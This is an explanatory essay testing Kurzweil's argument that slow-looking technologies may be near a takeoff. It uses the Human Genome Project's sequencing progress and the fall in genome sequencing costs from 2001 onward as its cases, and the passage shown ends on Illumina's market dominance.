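# Technologies that look slow before they accelerate, and what they show about forecasting

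## What the argument from slow starts says

Some technologies make little visible progress for years, critics call the work a waste of money, and then the work quickly succeeds. People who use the argument from slow starts conclude from these cases that a technology that looks slow today may be close to a takeoff, a period in which a measured capability, cost or output improves much faster than before.

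The usual example is the Human Genome Project, the international programme that set out in 1990 to sequence the human genome, or complete human DNA, within 15 years. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and sequencing means working out their order. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases. In the popular account, the project had sequenced about one percent of the genome at its halfway point and still finished on time.

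The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has done more than anyone to spread this account. Others have extended it to technology in general. *Has the singularity begun?*, a 2026 newsletter with investment tips from the Rational Optimist Society, presents AI, computing and solar power as following the same curve, a long flat line and then a "whoosh".

### Kurzweil's genome story

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) begins with biochemists who doubted the genome project in 1990. They had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome. Even allowing for better tools, they thought the whole genome would take a century or more.

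At an unchanged speed, sequencing the genome would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubles every year instead, the total after n years is (2ⁿ − 1)/10,000 of the genome, or 1.3 percent after seven years and 82 percent after thirteen. The job ends during the fourteenth year, and almost all of the visible progress falls in the last three or four.

Kurzweil (2007) gave a fuller version in a talk, where the sceptics return seven and a half years into the project and point out that it is one percent done. He answers that one percent, doubled seven more times, makes 100 percent, "and that is exactly what happened". (Seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128, so slightly fewer would be enough.) In *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (Spicer, 2009), an interview for the Computer History Museum, he said that one percent at the halfway point had been "right on schedule".

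Kurzweil blames the sceptics' mistake on what he calls the intuitive linear view. People expect the current pace to continue, and over a short period an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He illustrated the difference for Spicer by comparing thirty steps of one, which lead to 30, with thirty doublings, which lead to about a billion. In his book, he makes the same point with a parable about a man who owns a lake where the lily pads double every few days. After months of watching, the man sees that the pads cover less than one percent of the water, so he goes on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

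### Scales, curves and halving times

On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The choice of scale changes how the genome example looks. On a chart 10 centimetres tall, with a linear scale running from zero to the whole genome, one percent sits one millimetre above the bottom. With a logarithmic scale running from one ten-thousandth of the genome to the whole, it sits at 5 centimetres, halfway up.

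An exponential trend changes by a constant factor per unit of time. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes this as multiplication, where linear growth only adds. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it has no point where slow growth turns explosive, though Kurzweil often refers to one as the "knee of the curve". The bend that appears on a linear scale depends on the period plotted. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year graph seems to bend near its right-hand edge. On a twenty-year graph, the bend appears near the new edge, and the old one is too flat to see.

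Kurzweil conceded this in the 2007 talk. He argued that the effects on the world still differ, because doubling a network of 100 million computers matters more than doubling a network of a thousand. That seems right, but then the knee depends on what people notice or can use, and nobody can find it by looking at the growth rate. Kurzweil still uses the image, writing in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that the early 2020s brought the "sharply steepening part" of the curve.

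To compare exponential trends, forecasters use the halving time for something that falls, such as a cost, and the doubling time for something that grows. If a cost falls from c0 to c1 over T years, the halving time is

h = T ln 2 / ln(c0/c1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A cost that falls from $1,000 to $100 in five years has a halving time of 5 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about 1.5 years. For a growing quantity the ratio goes the other way up. The result is an average, and it can hide a lot: a cost that stood still for four years and then fell tenfold in the fifth would also give 1.5 years.

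People tell the genome story with different numbers, and the same formula offers a quick check on them. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a magazine profile (O'Keefe, 2007), quotes Kurzweil as saying that one percent was complete after seven years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* (2005) gives 2 percent after ten years, and the blogger akkartik (2007) gives one percent after nine. The table assumes a starting point of one ten-thousandth and a finish at year 15 in every case, and does not check any of the figures against the project's records.

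| Telling | Share done | Year | Doubling time up to then | Doubling time needed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Keefe | 1% | 7 | 12.6 months | 14.4 months |
| Kurzweil, 2007 talk | 1% | 7.5 | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| akkartik | 1% | 9 | 16.3 months | 10.8 months |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 2% | 10 | 15.7 months | 10.6 months |

The numbers in the 2007 talk fall on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and those in O'Keefe's version nearly do. The other two versions require growth about one and a half times as fast in the later years as in the earlier ones, which is a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of improvement. In those versions, a careful forecaster who extended the early trend would have expected the project to finish two or three years late. So whether we conclude that the project was on schedule all along or that something sped it up depends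 on a difference of two years in the anecdote.

Exponential growth also has to end. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then slows as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate, x the current level and K the ceiling. At one percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 percent of r, and at half the ceiling it is 50 percent. Early data therefore contain very little information about the ceiling. For most technologies the ceiling isn't known in advance, although it is for sequencing a genome, which has a fixed number of bases.

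### What Kurzweil concludes from the story

Kurzweil uses the genome project as an example of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that an information technology's power grows exponentially because each generation provides the tools to build the next. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he said that progress in general would keep speeding up "just as it did for the genome project". O'Keefe reports that in 2007 Kurzweil believed humanity as a whole was near its own one percent moment, and that computers would surpass human intelligence by 2027.

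Two years later he gave Spicer 2029 as the date for human-level AI and also applied the genome arithmetic to energy. He said world solar production had doubled every two years for twenty years and was eight doublings away from meeting all of the world's energy needs. At that rate, eight doublings would take until 2025.

### Three claims in one

Kurzweil and the people who repeat his story tend to run three claims together, and each of them needs different evidence.

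The most modest claim is that slow visible progress is compatible with a later takeoff. One real case is enough to establish it, and the arithmetic of doubling makes it plausible even without one. It is also enough to answer the sceptics in the story, who inferred from one percent completion at the halfway point that the project would fail. That inference is bad whether or not the figure is accurate.

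Saying that a slow start makes a takeoff more likely is a much stronger claim. Success stories cannot support it, because technologies that start slowly and stay slow are rarely written about. The claim is true only if technologies that later take off look slow more often than those that never do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 technologies eventually take off, and that in year eight, 15 of those 20 look slow, as do 75 of the other 80. Of the 90 that look slow, 15 will take off, which is a chance of one in six, compared with one in five for all 100 technologies. With numbers like these, slowness is mild evidence against a takeoff.

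Kurzweil can reasonably reply that his evidence was the yearly doubling of a quantity, not its slow start, and that his critics were looking only at its size. But his argument then depends entirely on the doubling, so the genome example gives no reason to expect acceleration from a slow-looking technology with no record of doubling.

The boldest claim is that forecasters can use the argument to predict a date. This requires a quantity to measure, its present level, its growth rate, the level at which the job is done, and some reason to think that the rate will last. For the genome, the number of bases defines completion. When growth is exponential, an error in the target level changes the date relatively little. If the target is ten times higher than expected, reaching it takes only 3.3 more doublings, or a little over three years when the doubling time is one year. An error in the growth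 rate matters much more. Starting from one percent, reaching the target takes 6.6 years if the doubling time is one year and 13.3 years if it is two.

Kurzweil says that in the mid-1980s he saw that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was doubling every year from about 10,000 nodes, and forecast a worldwide network for 1995 or 1996. He dates its arrival to 1993 or 1994. He scored this forecast himself, but the method was sound and the error small. His solar forecast was less accurate. In 2025 solar panels still met only a small part of the world's energy needs, so either the growth rate or the starting share in his calculation was wrong.

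Human-level AI is harder to date this way than either of them, because nobody can say what one percent of it would be. Kurzweil's estimate for Spicer relied on proxies instead: he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019, which he thought was enough to simulate a human brain, and he expected brain scanning to reveal the brain's methods by 2029. A reader could accept the hardware trend and still doubt the date, since Kurzweil himself called software "the more interesting issue".

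Kurzweil has also warned against the opposite mistake of expecting growth too soon. Investors in the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 had noticed a real exponential trend, he wrote, but they paid for growth far faster than the trend could support, and lost money. He sees the same error in the railway frenzy of the 1830s.

### Four ways to get a slow start and a fast finish

Forecasters need to know why progress sped up to decide what to measure, and even short accounts of the genome project disagree about the reason. Kurzweil describes smooth doubling with no jumps. The Christian Science Monitor compares the project to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the first pieces take longest. The blogger akkartik objects that one percent of the map was never one percent of the task, because the task included developing the technology for mapping. akkartik also calls shotgun sequencing a lucky break. In this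 method, researchers split DNA into random fragments and use a computer to reassemble the sequence.

Four mechanisms cover most of the cases that people cite. The first is steady exponential growth, in which the growth rate never changes and the early years look flat only because the quantities are small. The second is a threshold effect, in which gradual improvement brings little of use until it passes a critical level, when results change suddenly. The third is delayed returns to groundwork. People spend the early years on tools, skills and organisation, none of which shows up in the output that outsiders count. In the fourth, a faster method replaces the one in use and breaks the trend, and data on the old method give little warning of the change.

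## The Human Genome Project before and after 1998

The Human Genome Project sequenced very little human DNA in its early years because its planners had scheduled that work for later. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), a plan by the National Institutes of Health and the U.S. Department of Energy, set goals for the first five years, with a budget of about $200 million a year. It called for maps of the human chromosomes, cheaper methods and sequences from smaller genomes, but only 10 million bases of human DNA in long continuous stretches by 1995, a third of one percent of the genome.

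The main obstacle was the price. Laboratories that routinely sequenced DNA spent $2 to $5 on each finished base, meaning one whose accuracy they had adequately confirmed. At that price, three billion bases would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, and the agencies expected to spend about $3 billion on the whole project over 15 years. They therefore ruled out any sequencing project larger than a pilot until the price fell to 50 cents a base. They weren't sure that improving the existing method would achieve that, so they also encouraged work on entirely new methods.

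Researchers made maps first because they could read only a few hundred bases at a time and needed landmarks to put the pieces in order. A genetic map gives the order and spacing of landmarks along a chromosome. Geneticists work these out from how often children inherit two landmarks together from a parent. A physical map gives the distances in bases.

Researchers finished the genetic map in September 1994 with 3,000 markers, well above the goal of 600 to 1,500, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. Three years earlier, success had looked doubtful. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, by Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, who worked on the project at the National Institutes of Health, describes the markers then in use as slow and laborious to map. Geneticists then developed a new kind, the microsatellite, which any laboratory could test for with a common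 technique, and the mappers largely abandoned the old kind. Genetic mapping therefore also accelerated, on a smaller scale, because its method changed.

The physical map took longer. The 1990 plan called for landmarks about 100,000 bases apart within five years, but the agencies later moved the deadline to 1998. The mappers reached the goal in October 1998, with 52,000 landmarks rather than the required 30,000. Guyer and his co-authors say physical mapping was in some ways the hardest part of the project. The mappers copied long pieces of human DNA by putting them into yeast, but the copies often lost sections or combined DNA from different parts of the genome.

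Meanwhile, other teams worked on a bacterium, yeast, a roundworm and a fruit fly. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) at NIH saw these smaller genomes as a chance to "practice". The Sanger Centre in England and a group at Washington University in St. Louis greatly improved their methods while sequencing the roundworm. In 1994 their leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed starting on human DNA immediately, two or three years before NIH had expected to pay for it. NIH settled on three-year pilot projects, which began in 1996.

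### The critics

Most of the criticism came before the work started. In *Gene Sequencing*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Kushner complained that supporters had not realistically assessed the cost, the need or the impact. He pointed out that sequencing a virus of 49,133 bases had taken considerable effort. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, other opponents thought that the project would take money from individual researchers, that the technology did not exist, and that most of the results would be useless.

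Kurzweil says the sceptics returned halfway through the project. The closest match to this account is a review by JASON (1997), a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. They noted that 97.3 percent of the genome remained to be sequenced. To finish by 2005, the project would need to average 400 million bases a year, but large-scale sequencing capacity worldwide was about 100 million a year. (At that pace, the remaining 2.9 billion bases would have taken 29 years.) They wrote that most observers believed the project could not meet the date without significant advances in technology.

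JASON recommended more money for new methods but did not conclude that the project had failed. It also recommended continued work on Sanger sequencing, the method already in use, because nothing else was mature enough for the scale-up. This was good advice, since the centres completed the genome with improved versions of that method.

None of these accounts calls the project a failure at its midpoint. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint (1998)* reported that researchers were optimistic about finishing on time and within budget, though the department was unlikely to publish a pessimistic account of its own project. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998), a report in the journal *Genome Research*, called the new goals bold. A management case study from the IBM Center for The Business of Government describes 1998 to 2001 as a time of crisis, but the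 crisis was the arrival of a private competitor. Kurzweil's returning sceptics may well have existed, but there is much less evidence for them than for the critics of the 1980s.

### The share sequenced by 1998

The project was ahead of its own targets. The goals that the agencies revised in 1993 included sequencing 80 million bases of human DNA by September 1998. JASON reported that databases already held about that much on 20 November 1997. Eleven months later, when the project published its next five-year plan, NHGRI (1998) put the completed share at about 6 percent, or 180 million bases, and still called the goal of finishing by 2003 "audacious".

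Waterston later remembered a higher figure. According to Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, he said in a talk that the centres had produced a "disappointing" 10 percent when the project accelerated in 1998. The difference probably depends on what he counted. The 6 percent covers only finished sequence, which *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues, 1999) defines as having at most one error in 10,000 bases and no gaps, in stretches of at least 30,000 bases. It reports that around the end of 1998 the public databases held 227 million finished bases and 153 million unfinished ones, together almost 13 percent of the genome, so a combined total of 10 percent a few months earlier is plausible. Waterston may also have been thinking of March 1999, when NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot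 Project* put the finished share at close to 10 percent.

None of these counts supports Kurzweil's claim that one percent of the genome was finished seven and a half years into the project, which would be the spring of 1998. Felsenfeld and his co-authors report 84.4 million finished bases in February 1998, or 2.8 percent. One percent would have been about right a year earlier, since JASON's figures imply roughly 40 million bases, or 1.3 percent, in May 1997.

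### Testing the yearly doubling

If the project had been at one percent in early 1998 and had doubled its total every year, it would have reached 100 percent in late 2004, within the original 15-year schedule but well after the actual finish in April 2003. From the correct starting point of 2.8 percent, yearly doubling takes 5.2 years and ends in the spring of 2003. Kurzweil's growth rate therefore fits the second half of the project better than his starting figure of one percent suggests.

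The first half of the project was slower. Jared Roach began keeping a running count of the human sequence in public databases as a graduate student at the University of Washington. The count is now on the Strategic Genomics page *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, and he explains how he made each count in Strategic Genomics' *Methods*. JASON relied on his count for 1997. The table combines his figures for 1997, 2000 and the end of the project with figures from the 1990 plan and NHGRI. The last row uses the finished length he recorded in May 2004.

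| Date | Finished human sequence (million bases) | Share of 3 billion bases | Doubling time since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1990 | 5 | 0.2% | |
| November 1997 | 80 | 2.7% | 23 months |
| October 1998 | 180 | 6% | 9 months |
| March 1999 | 260 | 9% | 9 months |
| March 2000 | 571 | 19% | 11 months |
| April 2003 | 2,850 | 95% | 16 months |

The 1990 figure includes many short stretches that Roach would have left out, so the 23-month doubling time is only approximate. Still, the trend broke in late 1997. The total doubled about every two years before then and about every year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from November 1997 would have expected the project to finish in late 2007. Someone who assumed yearly doubling from 5 million bases in 1990 would have expected the genome too early, in 1999.

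Finished sequence grew from 6 percent of the genome in October 1998 to about 20 percent in June 2000, when the centres announced the draft. That is a little more than threefold, or about one doubling a year. The usual comparison makes the jump look far larger because it sets the same 6 percent against the roughly 90 percent covered in June 2000, most of which was draft sequence. This gives about four doublings in 20 months, or one every five months. NHGRI describes a draft as covering about 90 percent of the genome at about 99.9 percent accuracy, and a finished sequence as covering more than 95 percent at about 99.99 percent.

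This comparison understates the progress made in this period, because the centres had deliberately put most of their effort into the draft. It is fairer to count finished and unfinished sequence together at both ends. That total rose from almost 13 percent around the end of 1998 to about 90 percent in June 2000, doubling roughly every six months. Output did grow quickly, but comparing 6 percent with 90 percent overstates the growth, because the 6 percent leaves out unfinished sequence.

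### Why it sped up

The participants disagree about the causes. Waterston credited new and improved sequencing machines and competition from the company Celera. In the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000), Eric Lander, who directed the Whitehead Institute's genome centre, named automation, computing and organisation.

The new machines improved Sanger sequencing, in which laboratories make copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different bases, mark them with fluorescent dyes and sort them by length. The order of the colours then gives the order of the bases. Technicians had sorted the copies in slabs of gel, and JASON had listed the time and labour of preparing and running the gels among the method's main drawbacks. Capillary machines sort the copies in thin tubes and need much less handling. Human Genome News' *Human Genome Project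 Milestones Celebrated at White House* (2000) also credits better clones, the copied pieces of human DNA that the centres sequenced.

Craig Venter, who had earlier worked at NIH, led Celera. In the spring of 1998 the company told the public project that it planned to sequence the whole genome by 2001 and sell access to the data. It would apply shotgun sequencing to all the chromosomes at once, whereas the public centres worked through mapped clones one at a time. The public centres spent that summer comparing the two strategies and decided to produce a draft first, provided they still finished the sequence later. In the October plan they promised a draft by the end of 2001 and the finished genome by 2003, two years early. In March 1999 they moved the draft up again, to the spring of 2000.

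NHGRI attributed this last change to the success of the pilot projects and did not mention Celera. Russo, in *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*, wrote that private competitors were "nipping at its heels". Both explanations are plausible, since the pilots had made the centres able to go faster and competition from Celera gave them a reason to. But Celera cannot have started the acceleration. By JASON's figures, the total doubled in the six months before November 1997, before Celera had announced anything. That estimate is shaky, because Roach trusted his May 1997 count least. Even so, a total of 80 million bases in November is hard to reconcile with the old doubling time of about two years unless growth had already picked up. The pilot projects, which had been running since 1996, are the likelier cause.

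Extra money explains little of the acceleration. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* shows total US funding rising 19 percent, from $303.8 million in fiscal year 1998 to $360.6 million in 2000. Over the same period, the amount of draft and finished sequence grew about sevenfold. The allocation of the money changed more than the total. In 1997 the Department of Energy had spent $29 million of its $78 million on production sequencing. In March 1999 NHGRI gave $81.6 million to just three university centres, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next 12 months. These four centres and the Department of Energy's own institute were the five large centres that did most of the work.

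The five centres shared materials and protocols and held weekly conference calls. Francis Collins, NHGRI's director, said that the pilots had shown the hoped-for economies of scale. NHGRI also made production targets a condition of its grants, so its staff could cut a centre's funding if it fell behind or raise it if it did better than expected. Guyer and his co-authors recall that the institute's advisory council spent eight hours over two days discussing how to set up this programme, longer than it spent on any other funding plan.

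Producing a draft first let the centres sequence faster, but the result was incomplete. To finish a sequence, researchers have to close gaps and correct errors, much of it by hand. At some centres, this work and the assembly of fragments had taken up to half of all the effort. Postponing the finishing let the centres run their machines on new DNA. NHGRI dates the production of the draft to the 15 months from April 1999 to June 2000 and puts its cost at about $300 million worldwide. Finishing the sequence took until 2003 and cost about another $150 million. When President Clinton announced the draft at the White House, about a third of the combined cost of drafting and finishing was still to come.

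### What "percent sequenced" measured

The Sanger Institute's announcement of May 2000 shows that there were several ways to measure how much of the genome had been sequenced. The public centres had by then read more than 16 billion bases, enough to cover the genome five times. They had assembled these into overlapping clones with a total length of 3.2 billion bases, more than the length of the genome. The clones covered about 85 percent of the genome, and about 20 percent of the genome was finished.

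In the early years, the minimum length of sequence counted mattered just as much. JASON reprinted a table from Roach's count, apparently from the spring of 1997, in which stretches longer than 1,000 bases total 50.5 million bases, or 1.7 percent of the genome. Counting only stretches of 100,000 bases or more reduces the total to 16 million, or 0.5 percent. People who were there still mix up the figures. Guyer and colleagues write that by the end of the pilots' second year the centres had deposited 22.8 million finished bases, which they give as about 5 percent of the genome, although it is less than 1 percent.

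Smaglik's *A Billion Base Pairs Times Two* reported that the public project and Celera each announced a billion bases within a month of one another, and that it was still difficult to tell which was ahead. The genome's total size, needed to calculate the percentage sequenced, was also uncertain. Roach had expected about 3.1 billion bases, but the finished sequence had 2.86 billion, partly because the project left out some highly repetitive regions. The project therefore ended at 92 percent of his original total.

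A more serious problem is that the percentage sequenced left out most of what the money paid for. As the blogger akkartik pointed out, finishing one percent of the sequence did not mean finishing one percent of the task. NHGRI puts total US spending on the project at about $2.7 billion and the cost of producing the first genome sequence at between $500 million and $1 billion. The rest went to other work, including model organisms, new technology and research on ethics. The Department of Energy's yearly budget figures for 1991 to 2003 add up to more, about $3.6 billion, probably because NHGRI's total is in early-1990s dollars. By the end of fiscal year 1998, the agencies had spent 47 percent of that $3.6 billion and had about 6 percent of the sequence.

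The price of a finished base would have been a better guide. It fell from between $2 and $5 in 1990 to 50 cents at the best centres in 1997, halving every two to four years. By November 2002 it was below 9 cents, after halving about every two years. The fall in price therefore sped up only modestly, if at all, around 1998, while the share of the genome sequenced shot up. The planners of 1990 had also named the price at which large-scale sequencing would make sense. Forecasters who tracked the price could have seen the fast phase approaching, but with a halving time anywhere between two and four years, they could not have dated it closely.

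## The cost of sequencing a genome, 2001 to 2026

Sequencing costs fell fastest several years after the Human Genome Project had finished. NHGRI began collecting regular cost reports from its sequencing centres in October 2001, and its chart of the results, which runs to May 2022, has become the standard picture of a technology taking off. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, anyone who attends the annual meeting of the American Society for Human Genetics will see it at least once. (Wetterstrand publishes the figures for NHGRI.)

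The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $7.15 million in October 2007 to $7,743 in October 2011, the famous part of the chart. That is a factor of 923, so the popular claim of a thousandfold fall in four years is nearly right. The table compares those four years with the rest of the record. The costs come from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

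| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 13-fold | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 923-fold | 4.9 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 1.8-fold | 4.0 years |
| April 2015 to October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 3.4-fold | 3.4 months |
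| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 2.4-fold | 5.3 years |

The average halving time over the whole record is 14 months, which doesn't describe any of the five periods.

### Before and after the fast phase

The fall in sequencing costs before 2008 looks slow only in comparison with what came afterwards. NHGRI's chart includes a line for Moore's law, the long-term trend in the computer industry by which computing power doubles every two years. The line starts at the same $95.3 million and halves every two years. In October 2007 it stood at $11.9 million, while the actual cost was $7.15 million, so even in the slow phase the cost fell a little faster than Moore's law. NHGRI notes that people usually regard a technology that keeps up with Moore's law as doing exceedingly well.

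That lead over Moore's law came entirely from the first two and a half years. The cost halved every 14 months until April 2004, then every 2.3 years until October 2007, slightly slower than Moore's law. Some of the early speed may reflect a change in accounting. The cost fell from $40.2 million to $20.4 million in the six months to April 2004, and around 2004 NHGRI stopped counting the development of new technology and software as part of the cost. Either way, progress was slowing just before the takeoff, and the data from those last years gave no indication that it was coming.

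The fast phase was also uneven. The cost halved every 3.7 months until January 2010 and every 8 months after that. It barely changed between April and October 2010. Physics Today (2010) nevertheless reported that costs seemed to be dropping tenfold a year, and repeated a speaker's prediction of a $1,000 genome within a couple of years. In NHGRI's figures, the cost first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

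From late 2011 the cost fluctuated and fell little overall. It rose 12 percent between April and October 2012. Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* called this the first increase since records began, although the cost had also risen 0.1 percent in 2005. The fluctuations make the halving time of four years for this period very rough. It would be almost seven years if the period ended in October 2014, and 3.4 years if it ended three months later. In early 2014 synthesis.cc's *Time for new cost curves 2014* advised readers to point politely to the data if they heard someone say that costs were falling exponentially.

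The cost dropped sharply once more in 2015, then entered another long period of slow decline. Between October 2015 and May 2022, the Moore's law line fell 9.5-fold and the cost of a genome only 2.4-fold. A genome was about 600 times cheaper than the line at the start of that period and about 150 times cheaper at the end. For most of the time since 2011, the cost of sequencing has fallen more slowly than the Moore's law line, even though people show the chart because sequencing outpaced Moore's law.

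### How the two methods read DNA

NHGRI's figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, the genome project's method, which sorts dyed copies of a DNA fragment by length. An enzyme builds each copy base by base. Laboratories mix a small share of terminators into its supply, which are dyed bases that no further base can attach to. The enzyme picks up terminators at random, so the tube ends up containing strands of every length, each with a dyed base at its end.

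An electric field then pulls the strands through a capillary, where shorter ones move faster, and a detector reads the colours as they pass. One pass reads 500 to 600 bases. Throughput is limited because every fragment needs its own reaction and capillary, and the large machines of the early 2000s had 96 capillaries.

Next-generation machines read millions of fragments in one reaction. Several companies sold versions with different chemistry, but Solexa, a Cambridge University spin-off, developed the one that came to dominate. *Particle-Based Microarrays of Oligonucleotides and Oligopeptides* reports that Solexa had trouble processing the huge amount of data its method produced, and that Illumina, an American maker of genetic instruments, bought the technology in 2007.

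In Solexa's method, laboratories break the DNA into short pieces, attach a known sequence to each end and wash the pieces over a glass surface, where they stick in random places. An enzyme copies each piece until it has become a small cluster of identical strands. The machine then floods the surface with dyed bases. Each base blocks the next one, as in Sanger sequencing, so every strand grows by one base. A camera photographs the whole surface, and the colour of each cluster gives its next base. A chemical wash then removes the dyes and the blocks, which are permanent in Sanger sequencing, and the cycle starts again. After 100 cycles the machine has read 100 bases from every cluster.

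The saving comes from sharing. One flood of chemicals and one set of photographs serve all the clusters at once, so

cost per base = cost of a run / (number of fragments × bases read per fragment)

A Sanger run with 96 capillaries reads about 53,000 bases. A newer machine that reads 100 million clusters on a surface for 100 cycles produces 10 billion bases, or about 190,000 times as many. These round numbers show why the new machines could lower the cost per base despite expensive runs and short reads. Even if a run cost a thousand times as much as a Sanger run, each base would cost about 1/190 as much.

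The formula probably also explains why costs kept falling for years after the switch instead of dropping only once. A Sanger laboratory needed twice as many reactions and capillaries to double its output, and could save money only through automation and scale. Makers of the new machines could put the clusters closer together, enlarge the surface or run more cycles, and each of these changes raised the output of a run proportionally more than its cost.

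By Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures, NHGRI's centres increased their output about 2,600-fold, from about 123 billion bases in the year to October 2007 to 326 trillion in the year to October 2011. More funding did not drive the increase, since NHGRI's yearly budget for the centres fell from about $124 million to $110 million over the same period.

### The machines came before the break

On NHGRI's chart, the cost of sequencing a genome starts to fall sharply in January 2008, when next-generation machines were already on sale. The American company 454 Life Sciences introduced its machine in 2005, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the arrival of the Solexa machine and a competitor, SOLiD, in NHGRI's programmes to about 2006 or 2007. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a page that republishes the data, is therefore wrong to say that the drop coincides with the machines' commercial release.

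In January 2008, NHGRI began to use data from these machines in its figures. Its centres had been reporting which machines they owned since 2005. NHGRI often collected figures on a new type before the centres used it routinely, but kept those figures off the chart. In a Big Think interview, someone who took part in this work remembers that the major groups switched over in about 2007. He credits the earlier progress to industrialising the old method well enough to keep up with Moore's law.

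Buyers had reasons to wait. *Will long-read sequencing technologies replace short-read sequencing technologies in the next 10 years?* says that 454's machine had a clear advantage in cost and output from the start but took three years to gain wide acceptance, because researchers were used to Sanger sequencing and investors had money in it. The early machines may also have saved less money than that suggests. NHGRI's only figure based on 454's machine, for January 2008, is $102 per million bases, compared with $397 for Sanger sequencing three months earlier. Its April 2008 figure, based on the Solexa and SOLiD machines, is $15, so a centre that waited for the later machines could sequence at a much lower cost than one that bought the first.

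The bend therefore shows when a few large American centres adopted the new machines. It may also be sharper than the underlying progress. If the machines improved steadily from 2005 to 2007, the chart leaves out all of that improvement and then shows it at once. In the six months to April 2008, the cost of a genome fell as much as it would have in almost four years at the average pace since 2001, and an unknown part of that fall comes from earlier improvements.

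Genome sequencing is the clearest example so far of a faster method replacing the one in use. Forecasters could not have predicted the fall in cost from Sanger sequencing costs, because a different machine caused it. People who followed the machines knew two to three years before the fall that a cheaper method was on sale, but not how cheap it would become.

### What NHGRI counts as a genome

NHGRI calculated its cost per genome by taking the centres' average cost of reading a million bases, across everything they sequenced that quarter, and scaling it to the size of a human genome. For most of the period no centre sequenced a human genome at the stated cost, and human DNA made up the majority of the centres' work only from 2009. Real projects could cost more. The dog genome, which is about the size of ours, was published in 2005 and cost about $30 million, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio.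 NHGRI's calculated figures for that year fell from $17.5 million to $13.8 million. The gap is partly due to the dog project starting when sequencing was more expensive.

The costs cover what NHGRI calls production:

- labour, administration, utilities and chemicals
- machines, with the price spread over three years
- the computing directly tied to producing the sequence
- submitting the data to public databases
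- overheads

NHGRI's cost figures leave out quality control, project management, the development of new technology and software, and all analysis after the initial data processing. A hospital interpreting a patient's genome has to pay for that later analysis, which often costs more than the sequencing. NHGRI funded new sequencing methods through separate grants, so the chart shows the fall in cost without the spending that helped cause it.

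NHGRI also changed the coverage it assumed, which is the average number of times the machines read each base. It assumed 6-fold coverage for Sanger sequencing and 10-fold for the single figure based on 454's machine. From April 2008 it assumed 30-fold, because the Solexa and SOLiD machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time and short reads are harder to put in order. The cost per genome therefore understates how far the cost of sequencing fell. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost per base read fell about 4,600-fold, five times as much as the cost per genome, and halved every 3.9 months.

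Another change works in the opposite direction. The figures from 2008 on assume that a human genome sequence already exists. Computers match each short read to its place in this reference sequence, like someone doing a jigsaw puzzle with the picture on the box. The Human Genome Project had no reference sequence to work from. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the $1,000 genome is really "the $1000 alignment", and that the high cost of the first genome made the cheap ones possible.

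Machines that read much longer stretches of DNA can produce a genome without the reference, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality one at about $20,000. Compared with $7.15 million in 2007, the cost has halved about every two years, which is no faster than Moore's law. This comparison understates the progress, because the newer genomes are far more complete than any the centres could have made for $7.15 million. Still, the cost of sequencing a new genome from scratch did not fall a thousandfold by 2011.

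Even so, commercial prices suggest that the fast phase was real. *Genomic sequencing in clinical trials* gives the price of a whole genome as more than $50,000 in 2009 and less than $5,000 in 2011, a fall of more than tenfold. NHGRI's figure was higher than the companies' prices but fell at a similar rate, dropping ninefold between October 2009 and October 2011.

### Why the fall stopped

By the time the cost stopped falling quickly, most laboratories were buying from one company, Illumina. NHGRI's centres had used three kinds of next-generation machine, but at the beginning of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures on two of them because Illumina's had become dominant. A December 2019 *Complaint* by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put Illumina's share of the American market for next-generation machines at over 80 percent since at least 2013 and over 90 percent since 2015. It also alleged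 that Illumina had raised prices profitably without losing sales, and that its patents kept the Chinese company BGI out of the United States.

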